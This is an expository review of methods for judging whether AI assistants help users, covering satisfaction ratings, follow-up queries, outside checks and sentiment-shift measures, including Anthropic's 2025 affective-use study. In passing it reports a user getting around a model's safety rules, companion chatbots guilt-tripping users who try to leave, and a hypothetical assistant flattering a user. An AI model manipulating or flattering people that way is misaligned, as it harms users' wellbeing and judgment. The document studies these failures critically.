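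An estimate of time saved also has to include failed tasks. Suppose a letter takes 45 minutes to write alone and 10 minutes with an assistant, which saves 35 minutes. If a third of such letters are useless and each wastes the 10 minutes, the average saving falls to 20 minutes. That figure still leaves out the consequences of relying on a bad letter, such as the tenant's filing fee.

Researchers can check a model's estimates of how long tasks take against recorded durations, such as the hours developers logged for software jobs. They should check the size of the estimates as well as their order. A model that doubles every duration ranks the tasks perfectly but overstates the time saved. If a letter would take 45 minutes unaided and took 10 with the assistant, the model would estimate 90 minutes unaided and report a saving of 80 minutes instead of 35.

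### Why satisfied users and successful tasks differ

Satisfaction depends partly on what the user expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each person read a description of their model, which was accurate for a third of them and for the rest actually described a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

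People who read a description of a stronger model began with a higher opinion of the model than people who read about a weaker one. This gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of their work, which depended on the model they had actually used.

Morabito and colleagues then examined what correlated with changes in opinion during the session. An increase of one standard deviation in how far the model met expectations was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in opinion. Growing confidence in working with the model had a similar association. The quality of the finished work had almost no association (−0.01 on a questionnaire about usefulness and ease of use, and 0.11 on one about perceived intelligence), and neither result was statistically significant.

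The contrast is probably exaggerated. Expectations and opinions were both self-reports about the same model, so a person in a good mood might give high answers to both. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another. Noisy quality scores would hide part of any real link between quality and opinion. The questionnaires also asked about the model in general, not whether one answer was satisfactory. But the researchers assigned the description at random, so its effect is hard to dismiss, and two users can receive the same help and rate it differently because of what they read beforehand.

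Satisfaction and correctness also appear to be only weakly related in other settings. Hashemi and colleagues tested FActScore, an automatic tool that estimates the percentage of factually correct sentences, and found that its scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with satisfaction. Users often can't tell which sentences are wrong, and a correct answer may be too long or miss the question.

Chen and colleagues compared coding agents and found that GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven matching task types. Some of the user comparisons had as few as 35 ratings, and the benchmarks mostly test agents working alone on well-specified tasks. The results may therefore differ partly because real users bring different problems, and partly because they value things the benchmarks don't measure.

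Users can also be pleased with answers that the assistant should have refused to give. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts followed by positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than random prompts. In one of its examples, a user gets around the model's safety rules and then praises it for answering. This is a reason to be cautious about using satisfaction as a training reward.

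### Silence, rephrasing and abandonment

Many conversations contain no clear verdict, and the rules for handling them can change a satisfaction rate more than the choice of classifier does.

A user's silence is easier to interpret when the task suggests what they would do next. Someone who asks for the capital of Mongolia has no reason to reply to a correct answer. But if a suggested fix for a broken program fails, the user has a reason to return, although they may solve the problem alone or try another assistant.

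Users who leave no rating don't seem to have fewer problems than those who do. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions and found that users who left ratings sent more messages, but the agent's mistakes and the users' sentiment were otherwise similar in both groups. An analyst who counts a missing rating as satisfaction would therefore miss many of the same kinds of failures that other users complain about. It is safer to report unrated conversations as a separate category and show how the result changes if they are counted as satisfied or dissatisfied.

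A rephrased question is more informative, but analysts need to distinguish it from an ordinary follow-up. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied 2,061 exchanges from Naver Cue:, a Korean conversational search engine. Trained evaluators rated how well each answer met the user's need, and a GPT-4 classifier sorted the user's next question by purpose and form.

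Ratings were lower when the user restated the request, dropped or replaced one of its conditions, or criticised the answer. When users asked for more information, the answer had generally been satisfactory but incomplete. For example, if someone asks how to appeal a fine and then writes "I meant a parking fine", the first answer probably didn't address what they were asking. If they instead write "How long does an appeal take?", it probably helped. A rule that counts every follow-up message as a failure would treat both cases the same.

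These patterns are less certain than they look, because outside evaluators had to infer what the users wanted. Kim and colleagues also excluded answers that the evaluators judged complete failures, which may have removed some of the clearest cases of rephrasing. The classifier agreed with human labels 71–74% of the time.

How often people rephrase also depends on their expectations. In the acronym task run by Morabito and colleagues, people who had read about a stronger model sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them. The researchers interpret this as repeated attempts to get an answer the model could not provide. People who had read about a weaker model wrote fewer, longer messages and contributed more of their own ideas. A classifier that treats frequent retries as dissatisfaction may be right that the first group was dissatisfied, but this would be partly because of what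 they had read about the model.

A user who abandons a task, unlike one who simply goes silent, leaves it visibly unfinished. Message count is a poor way to detect this. Chen and colleagues found that sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages than sessions with Claude Sonnet 4, and they suggest that users were giving up earlier. In a sample of low-rated sessions, however, they found users sending many messages because tests kept failing or software was missing. A short session can mean that the agent succeeded at once or the user lost patience, and a long one can mean close collaboration or repeated failure. The last few exchanges are more useful than the count. Abandonment is likely if the session ends just after a third failed test, whereas a user who leaves just after the tests pass probably had what they needed.

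The hardest case is a satisfied user who got a wrong answer, like the tenant, because nothing in the conversation looks unusual. Some people write thanks out of politeness, so thanks can be misleading even as a sign of satisfaction. The tenant's thanks were sincere, but the letter was still wrong, and an analyst would have to look outside the transcript to detect the error.

### Checking success outside the transcript

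An outside check is possible when the request has a definite goal, the log contains the finished result, and there is a standard that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Coding requests often meet all three conditions. An analyst can run a function on known inputs and compare the outputs, or apply a patch and run the project's existing tests. Software can also check parts of some other tasks, for example by recomputing a sum, looking up whether a cited article exists, or comparing the deadline in a tenancy letter with local law.

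Running the code from a conversation doesn't fully establish whether the user was helped, because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. It can also pass tests the assistant wrote, if the code and tests are based on the same misunderstanding of the request. Tests that existed before the conversation are better evidence, though they may not cover what the user wanted to change. The analyst also needs the user's files and software versions, which chat logs rarely include. Coding agents leave a better record because they work inside the project and log each command and its output.

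Later actions provide weaker evidence. In the study by Chen and colleagues, user ratings had very small but statistically reliable correlations with saving a change to the project's history (0.10) and pushing code to a shared repository (0.12). Developers also push unfinished work, and the agent may have pushed the code itself. Continued use of the code a month later would be stronger evidence, but the log usually ends before then.

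Many requests, such as those for advice about a quarrel or a birthday poem, have no such standard, and the user's own judgment is a large part of what success means. Even the tenant's letter can be checked only in part. An analyst could establish that the date was wrong, but not whether a correct letter would have got her deposit back.

Analysts can also use outside checks, where possible, to test the transcript-based judge. For example, they could have Claude judge a thousand coding conversations from the text alone, then run the code and count how often the two results disagree. This would give an error rate for coding tasks, but the rate would not apply to legal letters, where the mistakes differ and users are less likely to notice and report them.

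## Measuring change in mood across a conversation

Researchers can't check advice about a quarrel or a bereavement with a set of tests, so they often look at whether the user sounded better by the end of the conversation. The usual measure is sentiment shift, the emotional tone of the user's words late in the conversation minus the tone early on. Anthropic used this measure in its 2025 study of support and companionship and published the prompts, so the procedure is easy to follow.

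### From 4.5 million conversations to one number

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from free and Pro accounts, taken from 6 to 18 April 2025. Claude first removed requests to produce content, such as cover letters and short stories, then kept conversations in which people wanted interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample, which Anthropic calls affective conversations. No category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few very heavy users can't account for the results.

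For the mood analysis, Anthropic also excluded roleplay, which was too rare to study, and conversations with fewer than six user messages. It does not report how many conversations remained, so the result covers an unknown share of the 131,484 conversations.

The scores on Anthropic's scale come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. It labelled the user's first three and last three messages as very negative (−1), negative (−0.5), neutral (0), positive (0.5) or very positive (1).

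Under the prompt, the model must rate only how the user expresses feelings and ignore the subject. This rule makes sense because someone can grow calmer while still talking about a death, and someone who moves from a divorce to a recipe hasn't necessarily cheered up. But one of the prompt's own examples counts "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive, so a user who went from crying to calm thoughts of suicide would appear to have improved.

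Messages with no clear emotional wording count as neutral, and in some kinds of conversation nearly all messages are like this. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions in public chatbot logs, found a positive interaction in only 1.23% of conversations and a negative one in 1.99%. People looking for comfort probably express more emotion. Still, a shift of zero can mean either that the user's mood held steady or that the user never expressed it.

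### The result and its validation

The slight rise in positivity that Anthropic found appeared in coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations. No change was the most common outcome, and the shifts formed a single peak near zero, leaning slightly positive. Anthropic also looked for two opposite groups, one becoming much more positive and the other much more negative, since these could average out near zero, but did not find them.

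Anthropic says in a footnote that the natural shape of conversations may produce some of the rise. People may sound negative when they first state a problem and more neutral as they discuss it, and thanks and politeness at the end could also contribute. The study did not follow users over time, and it did not examine extreme use or the reinforcement of delusions, so its reassurance about negative spirals applies only to ordinary single conversations. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot*, the physician Eric Topol called for longer trials, saying that very short-term relief from anxiety or depression is not the goal.

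To validate the sentiment classifier, Anthropic ran it on three public collections of labelled text.

| Collection | Texts | Possible labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | Positive, negative | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 84.1% |
| TweetEval | Tweets | Positive, neutral, negative | 67.6% |

The best published result on TweetEval was 73.4%, not far above the classifier's. Staff reviewed the classifier's disagreements with the official labels and attributed most of them to a difference in definition. The official labels record what the writer thought of the subject, while Anthropic's classifier rates the tone of the writing. A calmly worded bad review is therefore negative under the official definition but neutral under Anthropic's.

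These tests show that the classifier can usually tell positive writing from negative writing, but they are much weaker evidence about the shift in mood. IMDB and SST-2 have no neutral label, so Anthropic counted the classifier's neutral answers as positive. Those two tests can't detect confusion between neutral and positive, yet a user moves from neutral to positive when a plain question is followed by a warm thank-you. None of the three collections tests the five-point scale, and none contains messages to an assistant. Human raters labeled 100 real conversations that users had shared with Anthropic, but they checked the type of conversation, whether it was content creation, and whether Claude had pushed back. Anthropic gives no agreement rate for sentiment in those conversations.

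Subtracting an earlier mood score from a later one cancels any error that affects both equally, such as when the classifier rates every message 0.2 too low. But if the classifier rates long descriptions of problems too low and short thank-yous correctly, a conversation that starts with a problem and ends with a thank-you will appear to improve the user's mood more than it did.

### One conversation, several answers

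Suppose a woman asks an assistant a plain question about care homes (0). She says she feels terrible about moving her father into one (−1), that she promised him it would never happen (−0.5), and that her brother won't discuss it (−0.5). She asks what to look for on a visit (0), thanks the assistant for a useful list (+0.5), and ends by saying she is still dreading Friday (−0.5).

| Method | Calculation | Shift |
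|---|---|---|
| Average of the last three messages minus average of the first three | 0 − (−0.5) | +0.5 |
| One label for the last three together minus one label for the first three together | −0.5 − (−0.5) | 0 |
| Last message minus first message | −0.5 − 0 | −0.5 |
| Last message minus first message, after dropping the neutral opening | −0.5 − (−1) | +0.5 |
| Straight line fitted to all seven messages | 0.07 per message × 6 steps | about +0.4 |

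The second row assumes that a classifier reading each set of three messages as a whole would label both sets negative. The same seven messages then show an improvement, no change or a decline, depending on the method.

Anthropic doesn't say whether its classifier scored the three messages separately or together. The shift of 1.17 for the tenant's conversation assumed separate scoring. The choice affects the finding that no change was the most common outcome. If each end gets one label, the shift can take only nine values, from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.5. Separate scoring allows 25 values over the same range, so it can register small movements that would otherwise round to zero.

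A window of one message gives a lot of weight to "hi" and "thanks". Wider windows reduce that problem, but they exclude more people because they require longer conversations. They can also hide a change that happens within a window. Anthropic's two windows cover all of a user's messages if there are six, but leave out 44 if there are 50. A user who became distressed in the middle of a long conversation and then recovered would show little or no shift.

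Fitting a line to the mood ratings in a conversation uses every message. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people each hold three short conversations with GPT-4 on assigned topics. Another model rated every message from 0 to 10. The fitted line rose on negative topics such as depression (a slope of 0.94) and fell on positive ones such as gratitude (−0.37). The same chatbot would therefore score better on a sample with more unhappy topics. Participants averaged fewer than four messages per conversation, so many of the conversations would have been too short for Anthropic's method.

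A fitted line can be misleading when researchers pool conversations of different lengths. Only people who kept talking have a sixth message, and if they were more cheerful from the start, the line will rise even though nobody's mood changed. Heffner and colleagues repeated the analysis with each conversation rescaled to run from 0% to 100% and found similar results.

Some researchers track mood throughout the conversation instead of measuring the change from start to end. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025), a benchmark for emotional support by language models, summarises how positive and how steady the user's emotional path is overall. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026) plots a running average of sentiment after each reply. Each new reply tends to shift this average less as the discussion grows, so a late change of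 mood barely shows in a long discussion.

### The average and the people who got worse

An average shift does not show how many people sounded worse by the end. Suppose the mood score rises by 0.5 in 25 of 100 conversations, falls by 0.5 in 15 and stays the same in 60. The average shift is +0.05, the same as if the score rose by 0.5 in 10 conversations and stayed the same in 90. A company that wants to avoid harm would treat these results very differently, because 15% of users sound worse in the first and none do in the second.

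For this reason, Anthropic's histogram is more informative than its averages, though the written results don't include the share of conversations that worsened. A small group can still be easy to miss in a histogram. If 1% of 50,000 conversations showed a severe decline, those 500 conversations would form a barely visible tail.

Some people's moods can also worsen when the average doesn't suggest a decline. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) compared people's posts on the Chinese platform Weibo with what they wrote after its chatbot, Comment Robert, replied. Many who began frustrated or sad became more positive, but some whose first posts were positive became angry or frustrated, sometimes after replies that seemed supportive.

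### Precedents from cancer forums and crisis lines

Researchers used sentiment shifts to study support between people well before they used them to study conversations with assistants. In *Get Online Support, Feel Better*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2011) analysed ten years of posts on the American Cancer Society's forum for survivors and their families. They trained a classifier on 298 hand-labelled posts to estimate the probability that a post was positive, and it was right about 79% of the time. For each discussion, they averaged the probabilities for the later posts by the person who started it, then subtracted the probability for that person's first post.

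About 75% of people who began with a negative post sounded positive in their later ones if at least one other member had replied, and the share was higher in discussions with more replies. But the average change was only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both figures can be right because someone who moves from 0.45 to 0.59 crosses the midpoint and counts as having turned positive. Given its published error rates, the classifier probably also labelled about a third of negative posts as positive, which would make some people appear to recover when their tone had not changed.

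Qiu and colleagues could measure a change only in discussions where the starter wrote again and someone else replied, which were 23,164 of 48,779. Like Anthropic's six-message minimum, this requirement excludes people who gave up early, including anyone who found the replies hurtful and never returned. A later study of the same forum, *Understanding Topics and Sentiment in an Online Cancer Survivor Community* (2013), treated the starter's change in sentiment as a measure of social support and examined how it varied by topic.

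Mood shifts are larger in crisis counselling. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) studied 2,478 conversations about grief between Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American charity. A language model gave each message one of 37 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped as positive, neutral or negative. By this measure, 90.9% of texters began negative and 70.9% ended positive.

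The figure for starting mood depends on how Gong and colleagues treated opening messages. They skipped neutral messages and messages of one or two words at the start, so that "hi" would not count as a mood, but they did not trim the endings in the same way. No conversation could therefore start neutral, while 8.6% ended neutral, and a closing "thank you" could count as a positive ending.

Gong and colleagues sorted the conversations into five patterns of distress over time, including early resolution, late recovery and unresolved high distress. Each pattern covered about a fifth of the conversations. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84% of the time. Distress rose slightly, on average, after a volunteer asked a question. The researchers think this is because questions invite people to say more about what is wrong. If so, scoring mood straight after a question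 could underrate good counselling.

### Checking tone against reported mood

These forum and crisis-line figures don't include people's own accounts of how they felt, but some recent chatbot studies do. Heffner and colleagues asked participants how happy they were after each conversation, and those who had written more positively reported being happier. The chatbot's tone also predicted their happiness, even after the researchers accounted for the participant's own tone. Each side seemed to influence the other's tone, since the tone of one side's message helped predict the tone of the other's next message. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) likewise found that companion chatbots' emotional tone followed their users' over a dialogue.

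In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who spent two weeks using PAIR, a companion that asks about daily events and offers advice. In 1,093 sessions, participants rated how pleasant they felt from 1 to 9, before and after the advice. They gave these ratings before seeing the system's own estimates. The estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.67 before the advice and 0.61 after it. A simpler method that looked up the emotional value of each word had a correlation of only 0.32 before the advice.

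Estimates of mood that are fairly good both before and after advice can still misjudge the change. The users' ratings rose by 0.53 points on average. PAIR's estimates were 0.21 points too high before the advice and 0.13 too low afterwards, so its estimated rise was only about 0.18, a third of what users reported. This may be an unfair test of reading mood from text, because PAIR's prompts are instructions to predict how the user will feel after the advice.

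The change also depended on the starting mood. Ratings rose by 1.34 points in sessions that began at 4 or below, and fell by 0.11 in those that began at 7 or above. Some of this difference would occur without any help, since very low moods tend to lift and very high ones tend to fade. An average change is therefore hard to interpret without the starting scores.

*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier's ratings of sentiment shift with human ratings, which is a much closer test of measuring that shift than accuracy on film reviews. The study randomly assigned university students to practise mindfulness for 30 days with a website, a general chatbot, or a chatbot with structured exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage their emotions. A classifier rated the first and last messages of each chatbot session from 0 to 10.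 Two people then rated 34 of these pairs without knowing which message came first or what score the classifier had given. The classifier agreed with them on the direction of change in 82% of pairs, and its agreement on the size of the change was 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

The tone of students' messages rose by 4.28 points with the structured chatbot and 1.59 with the general one, a statistically significant difference. The students also chose one of five emoji before and after practice to show their mood. On the same 0–10 scale, their reported mood rose by only 0.61 and 0.14 points respectively, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Although the classifier measured the students' language well, their language changed much more than their reported mood. With only 27 students across the two chatbot groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference in mood. The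 emoji were also 2.5 points apart, so a student who felt slightly better might have picked the same one twice.

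## Does a happier ending mean help, or politeness?

In the mindfulness trial run by Ye and colleagues, students' messages became much more positive during a session, while the moods they reported barely moved. Part of the gap may come from who took part. The researchers turned away applicants with signs of serious depression or suicidal thoughts, so many participants may have had little distress to relieve. The scoring may explain another part. For each message, the classifier estimated the probability that the text was negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers combined the three:

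score = 0 × P(negative) + 5 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

A high score therefore reflects the classifier's confidence that the message was positive, not the strength of the feeling. "Thanks!" is plainly positive and could score close to 10, as could an account of the best day of someone's life. A student who opened with a plain question (about 5) and closed with "Thanks!" would show a rise of nearly 5 points, more than the average rise of 4.28 with the structured chatbot.

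A user's words can become more positive for reasons that have little to do with help. People conventionally end conversations politely. They tend to describe a problem before they discuss it, bad moods often pass on their own, and people pick up the tone of whoever they are talking to. They may also feel better only because the assistant agreed with them.

### Thanks and goodbyes

In 1973 the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks described how people end a conversation together. One speaker signals, often with "okay" or "well", that they have nothing more to raise, the other accepts this, and they exchange goodbyes. A phone call about a missing parcel can end with "thanks, bye" even if nobody has found it.

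Some users say goodbye to chatbots too. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions that run on language models. In some of the longest conversations, the share passed 50%. Part of that increase may arise because the search covered whole conversations, and longer ones have more places for a match. Still, Anthropic's mood measure only includes conversations with at least six user messages, so it leaves out the shortest ones, which are less likely to contain a farewell.

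Thanks probably affect the score more than goodbyes do. Suppose every conversation starts and ends at 0 on Anthropic's scale, except that 20% of users finish with thanks that raise the closing score to +0.5. The mean shift would be 0.20 × 0.5 = +0.10, even though the assistant helped nobody. The shifts would form a single peak at zero and lean slightly positive, which is the pattern Anthropic found. That pattern could therefore reflect mild help, routine thanks or both.

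The size of the effect depends on how many closing messages the analyst includes. If the analyst scores each of the last three messages separately and averages the scores, one thank-you adds only 0.17 to the closing score. The same 20% of users then produce a mean shift of about +0.03.

How often people express gratitude also differs between languages. *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (Floyd, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) used film of everyday life in eight language communities to examine 928 occasions on which someone asked for something and got it. The person who asked expressed gratitude in only 5.5% of cases, even counting "sweet", "good job" and nods. The rate was 14.5% among English speakers and zero among speakers of Cha'palaa, an Ecuadorian language with no conventional phrase for "thank you". English and Italian had clearly higher rates than Siwu,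 a Ghanaian language, while the differences between Siwu and Lao, Polish, Russian and Murrinhpatha could be due to chance.

If people thanked an assistant as often as they thanked each other in these recordings, and each thank-you raised the closing score by 0.5, the mean score would rise by 0.07 for English speakers and not at all for Cha'palaa speakers, even if both groups received identical help. An analyst might then conclude that the assistant served English speakers better. The real rates are probably different, because Floyd and colleagues recorded friends, relatives and neighbours and left out formal settings, where thanks may be more common.

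If people seldom express thanks for help they take for granted, thanks could vary even among speakers of one language. A user who sees the assistant as a tool, like a calculator, has little reason to thank it, while one who sees it as a companion may thank it every time. People who write in English as a second language may also have different habits, since learners report difficulty getting used to how often English speakers say "thank you".

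### Conversations that start low

A sentiment score can rise without any help because of the order in which people explain a problem. "My landlord has kept my whole deposit and I'm furious" is negative. If the assistant asks when the user moved out, the user replies with a date, which is neutral, so the score rises before the assistant has given any advice. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for its own result.

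Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to come before a more ordinary one. People are more likely to seek comfort on a bad day than on an average one, and many would feel better after an hour whatever they did. If early and late scores have the same average and spread, and r is the correlation between them, the usual prediction is:

expected late score = average + r × (early score − average)

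Suppose the average is −0.1 and r is 0.5. Someone who opens at −0.8 would, on average, end at −0.45, a rise of 0.35 without help. Someone who opens at +0.6 would, on average, fall by the same amount. These changes cancel in a sample that covers good and bad moments equally, but conversations about personal problems mostly start low. Classifier errors add to the effect. If the classifier rates an opening message too low, it is unlikely to make the same mistake at the end.

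Heffner and colleagues found movements of this kind, with people's tone rising on unhappy topics and falling on happy ones. They also studied a comparison group of 193 people who wrote journal entries on the same topics. People's first messages to the chatbot matched the journal entries in length and tone, so the groups seem to have started out alike. Afterwards, the chatbot group reported being happier than the journal writers on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was larger for unhappy topics.

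Regression to the mean cannot easily explain that difference, because both groups had written about the same topics, but the timing might explain some of it. Journal writers rated their happiness after about one minute on a topic, and people in the chatbot group after about five. Unpleasant memories had longer to fade in the chatbot group, so happiness could have risen more there even if the chatbot contributed nothing.

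### Warmth and agreement

The chatbot in that study was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, although it also followed the user's tone. On a scale from 0 to 10, the chatbot's fitted score is about 5 when the user averages 2, and about 8 when the user averages 7. So a user who drifts towards the chatbot's tone will usually become more positive. The user may really feel better, as when a cheerful friend lifts someone's spirits. The user may also be acting out of politeness, since a flat "ok" can seem rude after "I'm so glad I could help!"

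Users can think more highly of a warmer chatbot without any sign that it helps them more. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two customer-service chatbots, only one of which responded to users' emotions. The 30 participants considered the emotion-sensitive chatbot more trustworthy and competent, but it did not resolve more of their issues. A study this small could have missed a modest difference in resolution. Even so, a company that made its assistant warmer might see users end conversations more happily and wrongly conclude that the advice had improved.

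Relief from agreement is harder to dismiss because the person really does feel better. Suppose a man worries that he was cruel to his sister, and the assistant tells him that she was entirely to blame. He calms down, and his messages show it. If the assistant is wrong, he has lost a reason to apologise, and the quarrel may last longer. An honest reply might have left him sounding worse that evening but helped him repair the relationship. The flattering reply would still score higher on sentiment shift.

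Anthropic found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. The company notes that this may help people talk without fear of judgment, but may also get them used to unconditional support that other people rarely provide. The low rate doesn't prove that Claude agrees too readily, because most of these users may have said nothing that called for an objection. To find out, researchers would need to identify the conversations where disagreement was warranted and measure how often Claude disagreed in them.

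### How an assistant can shape the last messages

An assistant's reply to a goodbye can change how a conversation ends. De Freitas and colleagues studied these replies on six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back. The rate on these five apps ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. It was zero on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being.

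The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received a randomly assigned reply. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after an ordinary farewell, and 3.60 if the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. For many of the participants in the second group, a measure based on the last three messages would use only text they wrote after trying to leave.

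In the statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic. The extra messages were therefore not a sign of enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About 43% of these people replied politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. One participant reassured a pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough", which a sentiment classifier would probably score as positive.

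Closing scores can also understate how much a conversation helped. When the companion role-played grabbing the user's arm, about a third of users who kept writing reacted negatively. Their closing scores would fall even if they had found the previous 15 minutes helpful.

These were paid participants who said goodbye when instructed to, and companion apps have a stronger commercial reason to prolong conversations than many other products. But a general assistant can also influence the ending in ordinary ways. "Is there anything else I can help with?" invites the reply "No, that's everything, thanks!" If a new model version asks this more often, users' closing tone may improve even if the answers are no different.

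### Whether words match feelings

The tone of someone's writing may be a poor guide to how they feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, tested this with young adults who reported their feelings throughout the day and shared their Facebook posts. The number of emotion words in the posts neither predicted people's reported feelings nor followed from them. Simulations with more data produced statistically significant relationships, but in three of six models these ran in the opposite direction from expected. A company therefore can't assume that a relationship is meaningful just because it appears in millions of conversations.

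Human judges who read the same posts did much better, and their ratings consistently predicted how people felt. The posts therefore contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

*The Language of Well-Being*, a 2020 study by Sun and colleagues, found a similar pattern in speech. For a week, 185 students wore a device that recorded short stretches of their day, and they reported their emotions four times daily. Counts of emotion words in their speech were not reliably associated with those reports. Such counts can, for example, include the "great" in "a great amount" as a happy word. People who listened to the recordings did better, and their ratings had an association of 0.37 with students' reports of positive emotion but only 0.16 with reports of negative emotion, where 1 is a perfect match.

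That weaker result for negative emotion is a concern for detecting distress, especially as the listeners could hear tone of voice and a transcript classifier can't. The study also found that students felt more positive when they talked more (an association of 0.20), whichever emotion words they used. A sentiment analysis should therefore account for the length of users' messages.

A language model that reads a whole message works more like the human judges than like a word count. Quan and colleagues tested a companion system that estimated mood much better than a word list could. But a model that marks every "thank you" as positive, regardless of context, has the same weakness as the word list.

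Heffner and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence from chatbot conversations. They modelled people's happiness after a conversation using the tone of the opening message and later changes from that tone. A more positive last message predicted greater happiness, but the tone of the opening message had more than twice as much weight. When the researchers applied the model to the journal writers, whose data they had not used to build it, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the writers' average happiness.

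A sentiment shift discards much of that information because it subtracts the opening tone. Someone who writes cheerfully throughout has a shift of zero, while someone who moves from despair to a neutral tone has a large positive shift, even though the model would predict that the cheerful person was happier. Reporting the opening and closing scores alongside the shift would avoid this confusion.

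### What the measure can still show

Users' tone changes with what happens in a conversation. In Chen and colleagues' study of coding agents, user sentiment and whether the agent had pushed code were the two most useful features for predicting ratings. Users also sounded increasingly frustrated in the low-rated sessions where tests kept failing. People who ask for other kinds of help may not notice a failure as quickly.

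Floyd and colleagues' findings also count against treating all thanks as a reflex. Even English speakers expressed gratitude for only about one in seven of the favours they received from people around them. If users are similarly selective with an assistant, a thank-you may indicate that the help was better than they expected.

The lack of clear downward spirals in Anthropic's data is more robust than the slight average rise. Politeness can hide a small decline. If users' tone would otherwise have fallen by 0.05 and closing thanks add 0.10, the analyst sees a rise of 0.05. But one polite message does much less to hide a severe decline. If a user's last three messages score −1, −1 and +0.5, the average is still −0.5. Anthropic reports that large swings in either direction were uncommon, and routine thanks can't easily explain that.

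Even so, someone who grows more and more delighted with a false belief would show no decline at all.

### Tests that separate help from pleasantness

Analysts can test several of the rival explanations with the same conversations they used to calculate the shift. Other tests require an outside check or a survey.

| Test | If politeness or a pleasant tone explains the shift | If the shift reflects something more |
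|---|---|---|
| Remove the closing messages | The shift disappears | Users' tone had already improved before the ending |
| Mask the thanks and keep the rest of the message | The shift disappears | Users also express relief or calm |
| Compare with the same user's usual closing tone | The user ends most conversations this warmly | This ending is unusually warm for that user |
| Compare with routine factual chats | The shift is just as large in those chats | The shift is larger when people seek support |
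| Compare correct with incorrect answers | Users sound equally pleased with both | Users sound more pleased with correct answers |
| Ask users later | The shift does not predict their answers | People with larger shifts report feeling better or having made progress |

An analyst who removes final messages to exclude politeness should remove the same number from every conversation. Cutting only the polite endings would leave the angry ones in place and bias the result downwards. Even a consistent cut can remove real evidence, such as "I think I can finally sleep tonight, thank you." Masking would hide only the "thank you" and keep the rest. A fixed list of phrases would miss "sweet" used as thanks and many expressions in other languages, so the analyst should instruct a model to identify anything that serves as thanks.

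Knowing when sentiment rose also helps. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), a feasibility study, divided each conversation into a beginning, a middle and an end, scored stress separately from sentiment, and collected users' own ratings before and after. A rise in sentiment only in the final third is consistent with a closing ritual. A rise between the first and middle thirds could come from early help, or from users finishing their account of the problem. If sentiment rises at the end but estimated stress stays the same, users may just have become more polite.

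Comparing a conversation's ending with the user's usual closing tone requires linking that person's conversations, which some privacy systems prevent. The comparison also misses any help that the user receives regularly. If the assistant comforts someone equally well every week, each ending will look normal for that person and the estimated benefit will be zero. The comparison can therefore show that one conversation went better than usual, but it can't show that the usual conversation is useless.

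Analysts can use routine factual chats to estimate how much thanks alone contribute to the shift in sentiment. If the mean shift is +0.14 in supportive conversations and +0.10 when people ask for unit conversions or opening hours, only +0.04 remains to be explained. But people who ask about opening hours rarely start out upset, so this comparison doesn't account for bad moods that pass on their own or for people describing their problems first. To account for those, the analyst needs a comparison group of people who started equally low and received no reply or a delayed one.

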